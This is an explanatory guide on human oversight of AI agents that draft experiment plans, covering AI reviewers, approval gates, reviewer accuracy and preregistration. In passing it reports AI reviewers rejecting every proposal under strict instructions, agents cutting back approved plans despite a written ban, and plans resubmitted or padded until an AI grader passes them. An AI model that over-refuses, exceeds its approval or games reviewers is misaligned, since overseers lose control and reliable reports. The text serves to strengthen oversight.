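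Comparisons are most useful when the agent changes a plan. The overseer can get a separate review of each version, then ask an AI reviewer which is sounder, showing the two versions in both orders. But real revisions may change several things at once, so the choice will be harder to interpret than in Tampered ML, where each pair differs by one deliberate flaw.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Telling a model to look for faults can make it reject more plans of every kind when it judges them one at a time. When it compares two designs, it still has to choose one and reject the other, however strict it is.

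*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell weak research proposals from sound ones. It used 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the results left out. It classified them as weak or sound from the original reviewers' scores and excluded those in between. With ordinary instructions, 12 models passed an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals. When told to assume that a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong, they passed only 19.9% of the weak proposals but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

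On average, the stricter instructions did not help the models tell weak proposals from sound ones. With ordinary instructions, they flagged 26.0% of the weak proposals and 8.2% of the sound ones, a difference of 17.8 percentage points. With strict instructions, they flagged 80.1% of the weak proposals and 63.8% of the sound ones, a difference of 16.3 points. The difference did rise for Claude Opus 4.6, from 25.4 to 38.6 points. An overseer should therefore test new instructions on plans known to be sound as well as faulty ones.

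The original reviewers had seen each study's results, so their scores may partly reflect information that was missing from the proposals. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still passed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. However, GPT-5.4 detected severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment. When Ho and colleagues introduced such mismatches into 100 sound proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

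### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

A rubric gives the reviewer a list of requirements to check, which makes it harder to approve a plan on a general impression. Goel and colleagues used rubrics to train a model to write better plans. Another model extracted a research goal and ten requirements from each of thousands of published papers. The model being trained wrote plans for these goals without seeing the requirements, and a copy of it frozen before training graded the plans against them.

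For each of 100 machine learning goals, three experts from a group of 25 then compared plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's plans. The experts graded leniently, often counting a requirement as met when the plan addressed it imperfectly, so their preferences are better evidence than their absolute scores. They also rated 84% of the extracted requirements as necessary for a good plan.

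The trained model's plans were more thorough but more complicated. The experts preferred them for soundness 72.5% of the time, but for feasibility only 36.4%. Late in training, the grader's scores kept rising after scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, had levelled off. The later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the grader's scores, even though Goel and colleagues limited each plan to 750 words.

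An agent that keeps revising a plan to satisfy one AI reviewer could cause scope sprawl in the same way. The overseer can require every step to serve the question in the brief, and should have someone other than that reviewer check the final version. Another model may not adequately replace a person here. When three frontier models graded the plans in Goel and colleagues' study, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' (kappa = 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

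### Proposers and critics

In a proposer–critic system, one model drafts a plan and another objects to it until the critic approves or the system reaches a limit. In the system that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes, the critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agent adopted most of them.

In every run, the critic changed how the study would compare or measure something, but it never changed the agent's chosen question. In one run, the agent had planned to judge a method by how smooth its output was over time, but after the criticism it counted false alarms and misses on later years of data instead. In another, the critic pointed out that part of the expected result was mathematically guaranteed and so could not count as a finding.

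An AI reviewer can also catch a plan that addresses the wrong problem. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial system in which an auditor model reviews each proposal before training begins. The auditor caught a draft that targeted a different prediction task from the one it was supposed to repair.

In the causal research system built by Girshovitz and colleagues, the critic is more adversarial. One model proposes a study protocol, and a reviewer challenges its assumptions and looks for missing checks. The reviewer can approve the protocol only after at least two rounds, and only if the proposer has dealt with every objection. On vague questions, the full system identified the correct treatment variable in 83% of the cases that allowed a comparison, compared with 75% for a single model writing one script.

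The system with the critic was also more likely to finish without a usable confidence interval, doing so on 13 of the 33 vague questions, compared with 5 for the single model. Some of these were technical failures rather than deliberate decisions to withhold a conclusion. The system cost about $12 per question, compared with about 15 cents for the single model. Because the system Girshovitz and colleagues tested also generated artificial data and repaired its own code, the results don't show how much the critic contributed. Testing the same system without the critic would help to measure its contribution.

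A plan can come out of an automated review loop without the AI critic's approval. In *SciDER* (2026), the loop ends when the critic passes the work or the agent runs out of retries (two by default). The overseer should therefore ask for the critic's last verdict and any unresolved objections along with the plan.

### Can a model review its own plan?

A model can find faults in its own plan, but it should review the plan in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate whether code they had written was correct. The models rated a correct solution above an incorrect one about 99% of the time when the code appeared in a new conversation, 92% when they rated it in a later turn of the same conversation, and 89% when they rated it in the same response that produced it. The main change was higher ratings for incorrect code.

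Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause this bias, and giving it more time to reason did not reliably reduce it. Khullar and colleagues did not test research plans, but starting a new conversation is easy enough to be worth doing anyway. The critic in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) similarly sees the draft and sometimes a summary of the discussion, but not the full debate. Its instructions include checking whether the proposed evidence could come out the same even if the idea were wrong.

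It is less clear that models favour their own writing when they review it in a new conversation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own, nine marked their own down and three showed almost no preference. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) notes that the bias is clearest when models judge free-form text, which most experiment plans are.

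Disguising the author only partly solves the problem. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the preference returned when they removed more of the differences in style.

When an overseer asks a model to compare an agent's plan with a human colleague's, the model may favour the agent's plan because it is machine-written, even if the model comes from another company. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same items. The models' extra preference for their own text was only 1.9 percentage points and could easily have been chance. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

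Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 on average within a model family and 0.53 between families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies often made the same mistakes when grading with rubrics. Using a reviewer from a different family than the agent's is therefore sensible, but its agreement with the agent is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of combining several AI reviewers.

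### What a pass means for 100 plans

Suppose an agent drafts 100 plans, of which 30 have a fatal fault. An AI reviewer catches 70% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones:

- It flags 0.70 × 30 = 21 faulty plans and 0.20 × 70 = 14 sound ones, a total of 35.
- It passes the other 9 faulty plans and 56 sound ones, a total of 65.

A flagged plan therefore has a 60% chance (21/35) of being faulty. A plan that passes still has about a 14% chance (9/65), roughly half the original risk of 30%.

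The rates that Ho and colleagues measured can replace the invented ones. The table again assumes that 30 of 100 plans are faulty.

| Reviewer | Plans flagged | Faulty plans among them | Plans passed | Faulty plans among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 35 | 21 | 65 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 37 | 19 | 63 | 11 |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 14 | 8 | 86 | 22 |
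| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 69 | 24 | 31 | 6 |

With ordinary instructions, a pass from the average model lowers the risk only from 30% to about 26%. Strict instructions lower it to about 19%, but they also make the model flag most of the sound plans. Real reviews may be less accurate than these figures suggest, because Ho and colleagues left out proposals of middling quality.

To interpret a pass, the overseer also needs some idea of how often the agent's plans are faulty. If 10 of the 100 plans were faulty, the invented reviewer would pass 75 plans, 3 of them faulty (4%). If 60 were faulty, it would pass 50, 18 of them faulty (36%).

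Repeated submissions make a pass less reassuring. Suppose the agent rewords a faulty plan after each rejection without fixing the fault, and the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of missing it each time. The chance that the plan passes within three attempts is

1 − 0.70³ ≈ 0.66.

About 20 of the 30 faulty plans would then get through instead of 9. A reviewer that catches a fault once will probably catch it again, so the actual number should be lower than 20. The overseer should still ask how many times the agent submitted the plan and what changed after each rejection.

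### What to leave to an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is most useful for finding specific problems that a person can check quickly. If it reports that the filtering plan has no model trained on a random 60,000 dialogues, the overseer can confirm this by reading the list of conditions. A false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out. The reviewer can also look for missing parts of the plan, steps that contradict each other, and claims without a matching measurement.

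When an AI reviewer passes a plan, the overseer has no specific objection to check. The design may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed a fault or noticed it and dismissed it as standard practice. The plan may also depend on facts that its text can't establish. For example, rereading a plan to filter dialogues won't show whether the filter removes the inaccurate ones, so a person needs to read a sample of the dialogues.

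It makes sense to let an AI reviewer send a plan back for a specific, confirmed fault, but not to let it approve spending on an experiment. When a plan passes AI review, the overseer still has to check the main comparison, the riskiest assumptions and the intended claim.

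## Deciding when people review and measuring how well they do it

Agents can draft plans much faster than a person can check them, even with an AI reviewer's help. The overseer therefore has to choose which plans to read and when, and needs a way to tell whether reading them catches faults.

### Which plans need a person

Triage means sorting plans by how much human attention they need. The overseer can rank them by what the experiment costs, whether anyone can undo it, and what people will do with the result. The team in the filtering example might sort its plans like this:

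| Plan | Cost | Can the team undo it? | What rests on the result | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals in answers it already has | Minutes | Yes | Nothing yet | Nobody, but the agent logs it |
| Try a second filter threshold on a small model | $50 | Yes | Whether to plan a larger run | The overseer, for a random one in ten |
| Run the main filtering experiment | $2,000 and days of marking | No, the money is gone | The chatbot's next release | The overseer and someone who knows evaluation |
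| Try the filtered chatbot on live users | Little | No, users may act on false answers | Release to everyone | The overseer, a specialist and whoever answers for the product |

The most serious entry in a row should set the level of review. A rule based on cost alone would let the live trial through because it is cheap. The agent should not set the level alone, since it could underrate the seriousness of its own plan. A rule based on facts such as the budget and the use of live users is harder to get wrong. The random checks show whether any plans at the lower levels need a higher level of review.

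A plan for an experiment that uses up the material it measures deserves a careful reading, even if an hour on the instrument costs little. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs an instrument for analysing thin films. The instrument sputters away the film it measures, so nobody can repeat a bad measurement on the same spot.

### Where to put the gates

An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person decides. Ievlev and colleagues put two gates before the run. At the first, the researcher decides whether the planned measurements are right for the scientific question. The agent then turns the plan into executable steps. At the second gate, the researcher reads those steps, starting with the safety limits, and decides whether they are safe to run. Separating the two questions makes sense because they may need different experts.

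After both approvals, the researcher starts the run by hand. The agent may then accept a measurement, adjust a setting by an agreed formula, or repeat a failed measurement once at a spare location. For anything else, the system pauses and waits for a person. The one reported study took 8.1 hours and 35 measurements, and the researcher spent less than two hours on it.

Adding more approval gates does not always improve oversight, even when people have time to review. When researchers study how atoms diffuse as a sample heats up, the interval between measurements is part of the experiment, so pausing for approval would change the experiment. Ievlev and colleagues recommend checking such a sequence as a whole.

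The filtering experiment probably needs a person's approval at three points. The first is after version 1 of the plan, before the agent spends anything, and the reviewer should know the research question. The second is after the pilot, when the team knows how often the chatbot gives false answers and whether the filter removes inaccurate dialogues. This reviewer should be able to judge whether the sample is still large enough. The third is before anyone acts on the result.

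Reviewers need the power to refuse a plan, not just comment on it. If a reviewer doesn't respond, the plan should count as refused, or plans will go ahead unreviewed when reviewers are busy. Software should enforce the decision, for example by keeping the computing budget locked until a reviewer approves the plan, since a written ban alone did not restrain Safdar and Saadeldin's agent.

### What the evidence says about timing

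Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of schedules for human intervention. They ran *AutoResearchClaw*, a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper, on ten machine learning topics under seven such schedules. They scored each paper from 1 to 10 and counted a score of 5 or more as acceptance. Some runs were invalid, mostly because the system refused to write a paper without usable results. The published acceptance rates leave those runs out, but the last column here includes them as failures.

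| Schedule | Planned interventions | Valid runs | Average score | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before the experiment only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiment only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six chosen points ("CoPilot") | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Every phase boundary | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

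The six chosen points cover literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of the results, the paper draft and the final quality check. On one topic, advice at the design stage cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, which fitted the budget. On another, the agent working alone compared eight ways of validating a model and got zero for all of them. Its software warned about this, but the run continued and produced a paper. In the CoPilot run, the guidance included checking that the methods gave different results, and they did.

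Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either none or constant approval. The advantage over no intervention is plausible, though ten topics is a small sample. The evidence for an advantage over constant approval is weaker. The schedule that stopped at every stage included the same six stops and was supposed to supply the same guidance at them. Its additional stops were mostly plain approvals, which the researchers think added noise. It is hard to see why plain approvals would lower the average score by two points, so chance may explain part of the gap. Some extra pauses that CoPilot made when the system was uncertain may also have contributed.

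The interventions were also scripts, so nobody could get tired, misread a plan or change their mind. The paper does not clearly identify who scored the results, and for the validation topic the scores came from the system's own quality check.

How specific feedback is may matter as much as when it arrives. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent at Meta build two benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks for other AI agents. One tested whether a model can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism, and the other tested whether it avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. The researchers wanted tasks that were hard but valid, so they considered a benchmark better if models scored lower on it, provided it passed AI quality checks. Before the run, a person gave either no feedback, one sentence of intent, or a detailed specification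 with a selected list of sources.

| Human feedback before the run | Benchmark | Score of Nemotron | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chosen by the agent | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | Answers to reviewers | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed | Answers to reviewers | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| One sentence | Failed ideas | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Detailed | Failed ideas | 52 | 84.4 |

The agent received no results from either of these models while it worked, so it could not target their weaknesses. Detailed feedback helped much more than one-sentence feedback in three of the four comparisons, though only about six points more in the fourth. But each row comes from one run that produced ten tasks. The agent's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, also graded the answers and judged the quality of the benchmarks. Because the detailed condition included selected sources, nobody can tell how much the instructions contributed.

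A third benchmark gives cleaner evidence about feedback during a run. After five rounds, progress had stalled, and Li and colleagues split the run into two branches. They gave one branch three concrete instructions, such as building the tasks from complete files instead of excerpts. Nemotron eventually scored 48.8 on the benchmark from that branch and 83.8 on the one from the other branch, where a lower score indicates harder tasks. The branches shared everything up to the split, but this is only one comparison, and making tasks harder differs from designing a valid experiment.

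Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, suggest that human guidance helps mainly by rescuing weak runs. Claude gave 6.5 out of 10 to a paper that their system, PaperClaw, completed alone, 7.0 to one completed with human guidance, and 3.0 to a draft that had stalled without any measurements. The papers were on different topics, and no one tried to rescue the stalled draft, so the study doesn't measure how guidance would have affected it.

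All three teams tested their own systems, and none reports having independent experts score these comparisons. Still, an overseer has little to lose by doing what the comparisons support, which is to comment specifically on the design, review again once there are results, and get an early alert when a run stops producing usable data.

### An approval card in a self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements in a search for the best oxidant for making an organic dye. People prepared 28 small wells, most with a different reaction mixture. When the agent tried to start measuring, a card with Approve and Deny buttons appeared in its conversation with the researcher. The table compares this card with one that the filtering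 team could use.

| | Laboratory card | Possible card for the filtering experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees | The wells, the objective, the number of injections into the instrument and the measurement method | The comparison, the 1,500 questions, the decision rule, the $2,000 budget and the intended claim |
| Approval permits | Measuring the wells in any order, interpreting the results and repeating failed measurements | Training the named models, ordering the jobs and repairing code |
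| What stays locked | Other wells and methods, extra injections, approving a campaign, deleting records and altering the agent's log | The test questions, the marking rules, extra spending and the decision rule |

Denying the request leaves the plan as a draft, which the agent can revise. One approval covers the whole campaign, and a separate switch lets the researcher turn off the agent's access at any time. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

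The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12, including an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had switched on its access. The weak point was on the human side, where the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and needed 30 injections instead of 20, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record, bypassing the card. People will bypass an approval step if they can't use it to change a plan.

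The budget on the card also affected how the agent searched. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues replayed the stored measurements with different injection limits. With a tight limit, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one replay that allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. A person who approves a generous budget to be safe may get a less focused experiment.

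The software enforced the limits but didn't check whether the experiment was worthwhile or chemically safe. For instance, each condition had only one well, so the results could not show how much a repeated reaction would vary. The person reading the card has to notice problems like this.

### How many errors human reviewers find

Human reviewers often miss major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

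Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds one fatal error has little reason to list eight more. That explanation doesn't apply to the reviewers who let the papers through, who found fewer errors than those who rejected them.

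Training peer reviewers changed little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviewed ten randomised trials, only one of which compared how many errors reviewers found with and without training. On average, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in that result. It also concludes that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably make little or no difference.

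A tool that takes the reviewer through the checklist may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial completed an online training module, then each used such a tool to review a manuscript. They correctly classified 6.39 of nine items on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The items concerned whether the paper reported its methods fully and kept its original main outcome. Deciding whether a design is sound is harder, but an overseer could reasonably use a form that requires an answer about each comparison, assumption and claim.

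It is also hard to pick good reviewers from their CVs. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews. Most of the characteristics they examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics, did not predict better reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that a statistical or epidemiological background does help, and proposes testing reviewers on prepared manuscripts. A similar test is probably a better way than CVs to choose people to oversee AI-drafted experiment plans, since it measures how well they review.

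These studies concern finished medical papers. Plans are shorter and have no results to distract the reader, and the detection rate for them could be higher or lower. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a plan has no serious faults because one expert approved it.

### Leaning on the machine and approving by habit

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Even very experienced radiologists were less accurate with wrong suggestions, classifying 46% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

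The same thing could happen when an overseer reads a fluent AI review that calls a plan sound. To counter this, the overseer can take a few minutes to write down a verdict and their main worries before reading the AI review, then note what changed afterwards. Over time, these notes also show whether the AI review tends to correct the overseer's mistakes or lead them to drop valid objections.

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without much thought after seeing many similar ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied a related problem among 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders about their patients. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit, and less likely still when more of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians who tired of reminders ignored them, whereas an overseer who tires of approval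 requests is more likely to click Approve, because that clears the request and lets the work continue.

AutoResearchClaw can learn when to pause for review from a researcher's past decisions, and it pauses less often at stages the researcher usually approves. This saves time if the researcher approved those stages carefully, but it could make careless oversight worse by reducing the number of checks where the researcher was already neglecting them.

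Limiting the queue addresses the cause of rushed reviews, which is that agents submit more plans than people have time to check. Suppose a careful review takes two hours and the overseer has four hours a day, enough for two plans. If agents submit ten a day, the overseer can spend only 24 minutes on each or must glance at most of them. The team can cap the number of plans awaiting review and have agents stop drafting when the queue is full, or improve the triage so that fewer plans need human review.

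Rotating reviewers helps counter the habits a person forms by repeatedly reviewing the same agent's plans. A new reviewer hasn't learned to skim the paragraphs that are usually fine, and may know to look for different faults. They also don't know the project's history, so they should receive the brief and version 1 with the plan. None of these measures seems to have been tested on experiment plans, which is another reason for a team to measure how well its own reviewing works.

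### Planting faults to test the process

A high approval rate could mean that the plans are good or that nobody is reading them. To find out which, a coordinator can insert known faults into some plans and count how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers should agree beforehand that some plans will contain planted faults, without knowing when. Otherwise the first one they discover will look like a trap, and they will spend their effort guessing which plans are fake. The owner of a plan should also agree before it is altered. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers got permission from the original authors before adding ten errors to each paper. The coordinator keeps a sealed list of the faults and locks the altered plans so that no agent can run one by accident. After deciding on an altered plan, the reviewer learns what the fault was.

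The planted faults should resemble the ones that agents produce. In the filtering plan, the coordinator might remove the random subset, replace the reading of 200 dialogues with an unsupported citation, add a second language that the brief excludes, or widen the claim to all chatbots. As in a test of an AI reviewer, some plans should be sound, so the coordinator can identify reviewers who reject everything.

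Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many faults reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 6 of 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If they catch 24 of 40, it runs from about 45% to 74%. A team that reviews only a few plans a month should therefore combine its results over a long period, and should not use them to rank individual reviewers.

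### Estimating what everyone missed

Planted faults measure how well reviewers find the faults the coordinator thought of. To measure how well they find real faults, the team can have two people review the same plan separately, then use the overlap between their findings to estimate the total number of faults. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

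Suppose one reviewer finds 6 faults, another finds 5, and 3 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 3 of the first reviewer's 6, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If the second reviewer's 5 faults are half of all there are, the total is

6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Suppose one reviewer finds 6 faults in a plan and another finds 5, with 3 in common. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they found 8 different faults, so about 2 remain. The estimate is fragile when the numbers are this small. The estimated total would be 7.5 with 4 shared faults and 15 with 2. Someone also has to confirm the faults before they are counted, because false alarms rarely appear on both lists and so inflate the total.

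The calculation assumes that the two reviewers find faults independently of each other, and usually they don't. For example, the plan might contain five more faults that neither reviewer would recognise, perhaps because neither knows how much results vary between training runs. Their lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 10, but the plan would contain 15 faults and the reviewers would have missed 7.

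Faults that are merely hard to spot have a similar effect. Suppose a plan has five obvious faults, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and five subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds 5 on average. The expected overlap is

5 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1² = 4.1,

which gives an estimate of 5 × 5 / 4.1 ≈ 6.1 faults. The reviewers will have found about 5.9 of them, so the team would conclude that almost nothing is left. In fact about 4 faults remain, nearly all of them subtle.

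If reviewers talk to each other or start from the same AI review, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be even lower. But if a statistician and a chemist each look only at their own part of a plan, they will share few findings and the estimate will be too high. When two people with similar training both read the whole plan, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Does review cost more time than it saves?

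Someone who runs many experiments may object that the reviewing takes longer than the mistakes would. For cheap experiments, that is often true. A review saves time on average if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *t*,

where *p* is the share of plans with a fatal fault, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* is the number of hours the faulty experiment would waste, and *t* is the length of the review.

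Two hours is a realistic value for *t*. In a trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, journal reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript without training and 116.9 minutes with it. If 30% of plans have a fatal fault and the reviewer catches 30% of those, roughly the rate at which the *BMJ* reviewers found errors, the review pays for itself when a bad experiment would waste more than

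2 / (0.30 × 0.30) ≈ 22 hours.

If the reviewer catches 60% of the faulty plans, the threshold falls to about 11 hours. If only 5% of the plans are faulty and the reviewer catches 30% of those, it rises to about 133 hours. False alarms raise it a little further. Spending two hours checking an analysis that an agent can redo in 15 minutes is worthwhile only if someone will act on the answer. *L* then has to include the consequences, such as a useless filter staying in the chatbot for a year, which is a far greater loss than the experiment that led to it.

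Waiting for a reviewer can take longer than the review itself, because an agent that finishes a draft on Friday evening may sit idle until Monday. Approving a set of limits instead of each step, as the self-driving laboratory did, avoids much of this delay. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MatHarness* a two-week computational study of copper–zinc alloys in which an agent made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times. Nine of the interventions were approvals or answers to questions the system had referred to people. The company's collaborators estimated that an experienced doctoral researcher would need one to two months for similar work.

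This evidence comes from one project, described by the company that built the system, with no unreviewed run for comparison. It suggests that review needn't slow an agent down much, but it doesn't show that review prevented any wasted work. A team can test this by letting a random half of its middle-ranked plans go ahead without human review, then comparing how much work it later throws away from each half.

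## Recording the plan and checking departures from it

Even after a careful review, an agent may cut back the plan without permission, as Lee, Kim and colleagues found. To notice such changes, an overseer needs a log of what the agent did and a copy of the approved plan that nobody can alter.

### How preregistration works

Researchers in medicine and psychology keep such a copy by preregistering their studies. Before collecting data, they write down the hypothesis, design and analysis, then deposit the document in a registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records the date. In the paper, they report every planned analysis, explain any departures and label everything else exploratory. Readers can then distinguish a prediction from an explanation that somebody thought of after seeing the results.

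Registered Reports add a review of the plan's quality, which a registry doesn't provide. The researchers first send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers criticise the design while it can still change. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They then run the study and add the results and discussion. Reviewers read the paper again to check that the study followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence. Requiring approval before a run serves a similar purpose within a team.

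Preregistration is less common in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that the field's journals and conferences do not require it, although the NeurIPS conference held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

A record constrains a study only if it is specific. According to Vaccaro, "GPT-4" is not specific enough, because several versions have had that name and providers may change a model's behaviour without renaming it. The record should give the exact version, the date of access, the full text of the prompts, the sampling settings, and the limits on answer length and retries. Researchers who plan to test whether a result holds across several models or prompts should list them all in advance and report them all. A result that holds in three models is much weaker evidence if the researchers tested six and left out the three where it failed.

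The record for the filtering experiment needs the filter's version and threshold, the list of 60,000 dialogues it selected, the random seed used to pick the other 60,000, the file of test questions and the instructions for the people marking the answers. "Train on the good dialogues" would leave almost all of this unspecified. A useful test is whether two people who have never met could run the same experiment from the record and reach the same verdict from the same numbers.

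### What the evidence from human research shows

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers. Part of the difference may come from which studies researchers submit as Registered Reports, since many are replications of findings that somebody already doubted. But 96% is implausibly high for honest tests of uncertain ideas, so selective reporting probably explains much of the difference.

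The evidence for preregistration without a journal's review is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2024), by van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

One reason may be that many registrations are vague. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker and colleagues, 2020) compared 53 registrations that followed a detailed template with 53 that followed a loose one. The detailed template left researchers less room to choose their analysis afterwards, but neither template eliminated that room entirely. Assessors agreed on the number of hypotheses in a registration only 14% of the time.

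Another reason is that researchers depart from their plans without telling readers. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked the preregistered studies that *Psychological Science* published between early 2015 and late 2017 against their plans. Every study departed from its plan, and all but one had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed. These researchers were early adopters, and practice may have improved since, but a registration offers little protection if nobody compares it with the paper.

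### What registration can't repair

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi and colleagues argue that a strong theory already limits what researchers can predict, so writing the prediction down first adds little. If the theory is weak, the prediction is close to arbitrary, and confirming it teaches little even if it was preregistered. On this view, preregistration may also make poor studies look more rigorous than they are.

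The critics are right that registration can't improve a design. Even if the team had registered the agent's first filtering plan in full and followed it exactly, they still couldn't have separated the filter's effect from the effect of less training.

Defenders reply that preregistration was meant to solve a narrower problem. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who helped to popularise it, compared it in 2021 to random assignment and called it "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science". Random assignment doesn't make a question worth asking, but researchers use it because it removes one source of error. Registration similarly makes it harder to choose an analysis because of its result. Both sides accept that somebody has to judge the design. An agent can produce a detailed, well-formatted registration of a bad experiment in seconds, so an overseer shouldn't take a thorough record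 as a sign that anyone has judged the design.

### Pilots that take minutes

Preregistration relies on researchers committing to a plan before they can know the results. In studies with human participants, the cost of recruiting them helps to deter researchers from running the experiment first. But an AI agent can run a whole experiment several times in a morning and then register the version that worked.

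The economist John Horton and colleagues write that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro discusses their argument and concludes instead that preregistration is useful for such experiments, because researchers will try many versions when each costs almost nothing, and readers can't see the ones they dropped. Publishing the final code doesn't help, because it lets others repeat only the version the researchers kept.

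Suppose an agent runs independent tests of ten versions of the dialogue filter, each at the 5% level, and none of the versions works. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 40%. The agent then registers the best-scoring version and repeats its test with the same models and questions to confirm the result. The repeat is bound to give the same result, so the chance of a false positive is still about 40%, although the paper now describes a single preregistered test. Testing the chosen version on new questions instead would lower the chance to 5%, because the agent would be running only one test, and luck in the pilot couldn't affect it.

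To test the filter, the team also has to train new models, because a single model's results on new questions could still be due to luck in training.

The record needs a list of earlier runs and some data that none of them used. The list should come from the log of computing jobs, because an agent may omit failed attempts. Vaccaro asks researchers to state how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. These practices are not misconduct, but readers will trust a result from the fifteenth prompt less than one from the first.

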